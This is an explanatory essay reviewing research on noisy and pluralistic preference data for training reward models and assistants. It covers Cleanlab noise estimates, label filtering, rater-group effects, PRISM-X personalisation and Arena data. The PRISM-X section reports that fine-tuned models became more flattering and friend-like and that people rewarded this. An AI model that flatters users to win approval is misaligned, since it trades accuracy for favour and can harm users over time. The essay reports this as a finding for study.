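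Training with automatic checks appears to tolerate errors less well than training with a reward model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on problems with wrong reference answers and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe level. None of the algorithms meant to handle noise recovered the lost accuracy. One likely reason for the difference is that a reward model pools thousands of similar comparisons before it scores the assistant's responses, so isolated errors partly cancel, while a wrong reference answer directly rewards a wrong solution to that problem. The two kinds of experiment also measure different things, since a reward model can still rank responses correctly when the gaps between their scores have nearly disappeared.

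### Is 39% of HH-RLHF wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated how much of five well-known datasets is noise. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose label doesn't fit what a trained classifier predicts for them:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
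| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues' method can't show that 39% of Anthropic's rankers' choices were mistakes, because it evaluates single responses, not pairs; 321,600 is about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset. Each response was presumably labelled good if it had won its comparison and bad if it had lost. But a mediocre response can beat a terrible one, and a good response can lose to an excellent one. In both cases the ranker chose correctly, yet a classifier that evaluates one response at a time would flag the label as wrong.

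To see how large this effect can be, suppose each response's quality is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and rankers always choose the better of two responses. A response of quality 0.7 then wins 70% of its comparisons, so the best guess for its label is "good", which is wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all qualities, the best possible guess disagrees with the label for 25% of responses, even though the rankers made no mistakes. This share rises if the two responses in a pair are similar in quality, as two answers from the same model often are. Cleanlab sets its own thresholds, so it would not flag exactly these responses, but it would still flag some correct labels as errors.

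The table fits this explanation. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF contain absolute ratings of each response, and few of their labels look wrong. HH-RLHF and SHP, which is built from votes on Reddit comments, contain only comparisons.

If 39% of the votes were random errors, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the recorded choices. The DeBERTa model in *Aligning to Illusions* matched more than 61% even after the researchers swapped another 30% of its training labels, which is a second reason to doubt that so many votes are random errors. The votes could still contain errors that follow a pattern, because a reward model can learn the pattern and reproduce it.

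The method also cannot distinguish error from disagreement. Like reliability weights, it can flag a sincere minority preference as well as a careless click. Repeated comparisons by the same people could separate the two, but HH-RLHF has no ranker identifiers, so those comparisons cannot be found.

### Filtering the data

Pan and colleagues also propose a filter, SelectiveRM, which compares each response's label with those of similar texts and leaves out the worst-fitting fraction, equal to the estimated noise rate. They tested it on the three datasets with few flagged labels, after flipping 20% of the training labels but none of the test labels. On HelpSteer, the model's scores explained 31% of the variation in the test labels, up from 9% with ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they explained 77%, up from 64%.

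The gains for the trained assistant were smaller. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V3, rated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to requests designed to get around its safety training. On a set of 2,000 such requests, safe responses rose from 72.7% to 74.5%, a difference that chance could explain if the two models' results were independent. On a set meant to elicit toxic text, they rose from 21.7% to 26.8%. No users took part. The experiment shows that the filter can find flips the researchers planted, but not what it would do to sincere minority votes, which also contradict their neighbours. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent than incorrect ones.

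In an early example of filtering by rank, Köpf and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Falcon 40B, an open model, for the OpenAssistant project in 2023. They trained one on only the top-ranked conversation threads and the other on a broader mixture that included other datasets. The top-ranked version scored higher on the chat test judged by AI (1,192 points against 1,053) but solved fewer programming problems (9% against 13%). Because the mixture included other datasets, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranks, but it suggests that choosing the threads volunteers liked best improved chat style more than the ability to complete tasks.

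Recent projects put more effort into selecting and checking comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 40,000 human comparisons covering science, programming and many languages. Reward models trained on them scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier results. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million pairs. People verified a small part, language models used that part to guide their checks of the rest, and 26 million pairs went into training. The resulting models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, led seven benchmarks at the time. Based on their own tests, the researchers attribute this to the curation as well as the volume.

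These results are good evidence for checking labels, but only for questions that have a right answer. Benchmarks for reward models mark one response in each pair as correct, so a filter can discard every comparison on which reasonable people differ without lowering the score, even if the assistant becomes worse for the people whose votes were discarded.

A developer can also add information to pairs instead of removing them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on labels rating each response as good, normal or bad, as well as on which response had won. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on tasks with checkable answers from 66.1% to 67.3% but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. The paper says the labels were probably noisy, because GPT-4o assigned them and people corrected them only where an answer could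 be checked. On role-play conversations with careful manual labels, a smaller model improved on every measure, and its overall score rose from 68.1 to 70.2. Quality labels therefore seem worth using in training, but inaccurate ones can do as much harm as good.

### Rater groups, scales and merging

Most of these experiments start from a single label per item and treat departures from it as noise. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead started from people who disagreed and tested how several common design choices affected the trained models.

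One study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, many of them hostile, from a model without safety training. The five-point scales covered toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they gave differing ratings in 85% of cases.

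Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, which the paper summarises as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If 40% of women called a response toxic, about 35% of men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. People in their fifties had 41% lower odds than those under 31 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness. Agreement within each group was still low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a chance-corrected scale.

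The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for whether each one was emotionally aware.

Models trained on liberals' ratings produced emotionally aware responses about 5 percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white and Black participants' ratings also differed by about 5 points. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. These effects were small but held across the seven models.

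It's harder to say which models were better, because GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness and its standard may be closer to that of white liberals. A model trained on conservatives' ratings could have become more emotionally aware by conservatives' standards and still have scored lower. Two experts agreed with the judge 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 responses, too few to settle the point. The study shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but the participants never rated the trained models' responses, so it doesn't show that any group got a model it liked better.

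The number of points on the scale mattered somewhat more. Training on the five-point toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with the untrained model. Training on the same ratings collapsed to three points lowered it by 0.225, and collapsed to two points by 0.198, so the full scale was 22% more effective than the two-point one. But everyone had used the five-point scale, and the two-point version dropped neutral answers, so the experiment measures the effect of discarding information after collection, and people given only two options might answer differently.

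The largest differences came from how the researchers handled disagreement:

| Ratings used for training | Items available | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, and conclude that disagreement is a useful signal. But keeping every rating also produced three times as many training items as majority voting. Keeping only unanimous ratings left very few items, which may be the only reason that method did badly.

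The comparison between averages and majority votes is fairer, since both give one label to each of the same responses, and averaging still did much better. Part of the reason is that majority voting suits a five-point scale badly. Two people who choose different points have no majority, three often don't either, and the researchers broke these ties at random. The "majority" was therefore often one person's opinion, which would explain why it did hardly better than using one person's rating throughout. The result is a good reason not to use majority votes on rating scales. It doesn't show whether averaging helped by reflecting minority views or by cancelling some of the raters' random errors, since it does both.

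The last experiment compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The models learned from toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together:

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | −0.159 | −0.020 |
| Emotional awareness | +0.084 | +0.029 |

DPO's effect was about eight times as large as GRPO's on toxicity and three times as large on emotional awareness. This is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, since Lambert finds that it has produced better results elsewhere. GRPO requires a score for each new response, but the participants had rated only earlier responses. The paper describes a table that converts human ratings into scores, but no reward model to predict ratings for new text. If every response in a group received the same score, GRPO would have had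 no signal about which responses were better.

Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional awareness ratings (0.083). Models may thus have learned much the same thing from both sets of ratings, something like "be polite". General knowledge changed little in most cases, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a 1,000-question test fell by 5.5 points after training on the unanimous ratings.

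### Do ranker profiles help real users?

PRISM's profiles make it possible to train an assistant for one person instead of a group. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this on the people themselves. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 participants came back and talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters
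- the same model fine-tuned with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings
- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings with an added component for each person
- a Llama model with a description of the person in its instructions

The personal component uses the ranker identifier to learn a set of weights for each person. These weights mix a shared bank of learned patterns into the equivalent of ten extra tokens at the start of the prompt. The tokens represent whatever helped to predict that person's ratings, and they don't spell out words. The loss combines a term that uses the person's own tokens with one that uses a generic set, so the model can also be used for people who aren't in the training data.

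| | First response chosen as favourite | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model | Willingness to pay per week, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

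Ratings were on a 100-point scale, and the payments were hypothetical. Tuning on pooled ratings produced about three-quarters of the total improvement, and personal tuning added only 1.5 points. People's final rankings of the four models showed no significant difference between personal and pooled tuning.

More surprisingly, models given a written description of the user did worse than one that knew nothing about the user. Models given only demographic details such as age, gender and employment had an average rating of 52, those also given a summary of the person's past conversations and preferences had 59, and the personally tuned model had 65. An identifier that links someone's rankings was therefore more useful for personalisation than a form about who they are. Participants also found methods based on their own ratings and stated wishes much more acceptable (74 out of 100) than methods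 that infer their preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53).

Response length explains much of the difference between the models. First responses averaged 355 characters from the fine-tuned models, 306 from the standard model and 262 from the models with descriptions. Each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, length alone would multiply the odds by 1.25 for the fine-tuned models and 0.82 for the models with descriptions, relative to the standard model. The actual figures were 1.31 for pooled tuning, 1.46 for personal tuning and 0.80 for descriptions. So the descriptions may have done little harm beyond making responses shorter, and most of pooled tuning's advantage may come from length. Personal tuning kept a significant advantage after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

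Fine-tuning also made the models more specific, more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. GPT-5.4 scored these traits from 1 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to people's ratings at a given length:

| Trait | Increase from fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Flattery | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
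| Acting like a friend | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Each contribution is the product of the two columns before it and is only rough, because the estimates are correlations. The contributions suggest that people mostly rewarded concrete answers, a real improvement, but that nearly half of the benefit from these three traits came from flattery and friendliness. PRISM-X is unusual in showing a gain for people and not just on a benchmark. The gain is in people's preferences after less than an hour, and the paper warns that some of the same traits could do harm over a longer period.

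To test whether AI could have replaced the participants, the study also had GPT-4o play each of them using their PRISM profile. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, its rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the overall human results. But it picked a given person's favourite only 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked pooled tuning above personal tuning, the reverse of the human order, so an AI judge can apparently tell a good model from a poor one and still get the wrong answer to the question the study was designed to ask.

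### Training on Arena's data

Arena's votes and conversations are valuable to developers partly because they show what visitors ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the largest companies had an unfair advantage because they received far more of this data than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of it, while 83 open models together received about 30%.

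*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from Arena, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, so the model had become better at the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write without gaining general knowledge.

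LMArena replied that the 112% did not describe its leaderboard. The objection is correct. ArenaHard is a fixed benchmark on which a language model judges the responses instead of the site's visitors, so the experiment can't show how many places a company would gain on the real leaderboard. But ArenaHard's designers chose its prompts and judging method to predict Arena's rankings, so a model that trains on the site's prompts should have some advantage on the leaderboard too.

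Training on Arena data is not necessarily cheating. Arena's prompts come from people who want answers, and a model that learns to handle them may serve those people better. It becomes a problem when readers take the model's rank as evidence of general ability. Researchers could enter the models trained on different amounts of Arena data under anonymous names to see whether visitors prefer the one with the most. They could also test the same models on questions from people who have never used the site, to see whether anyone else benefits.
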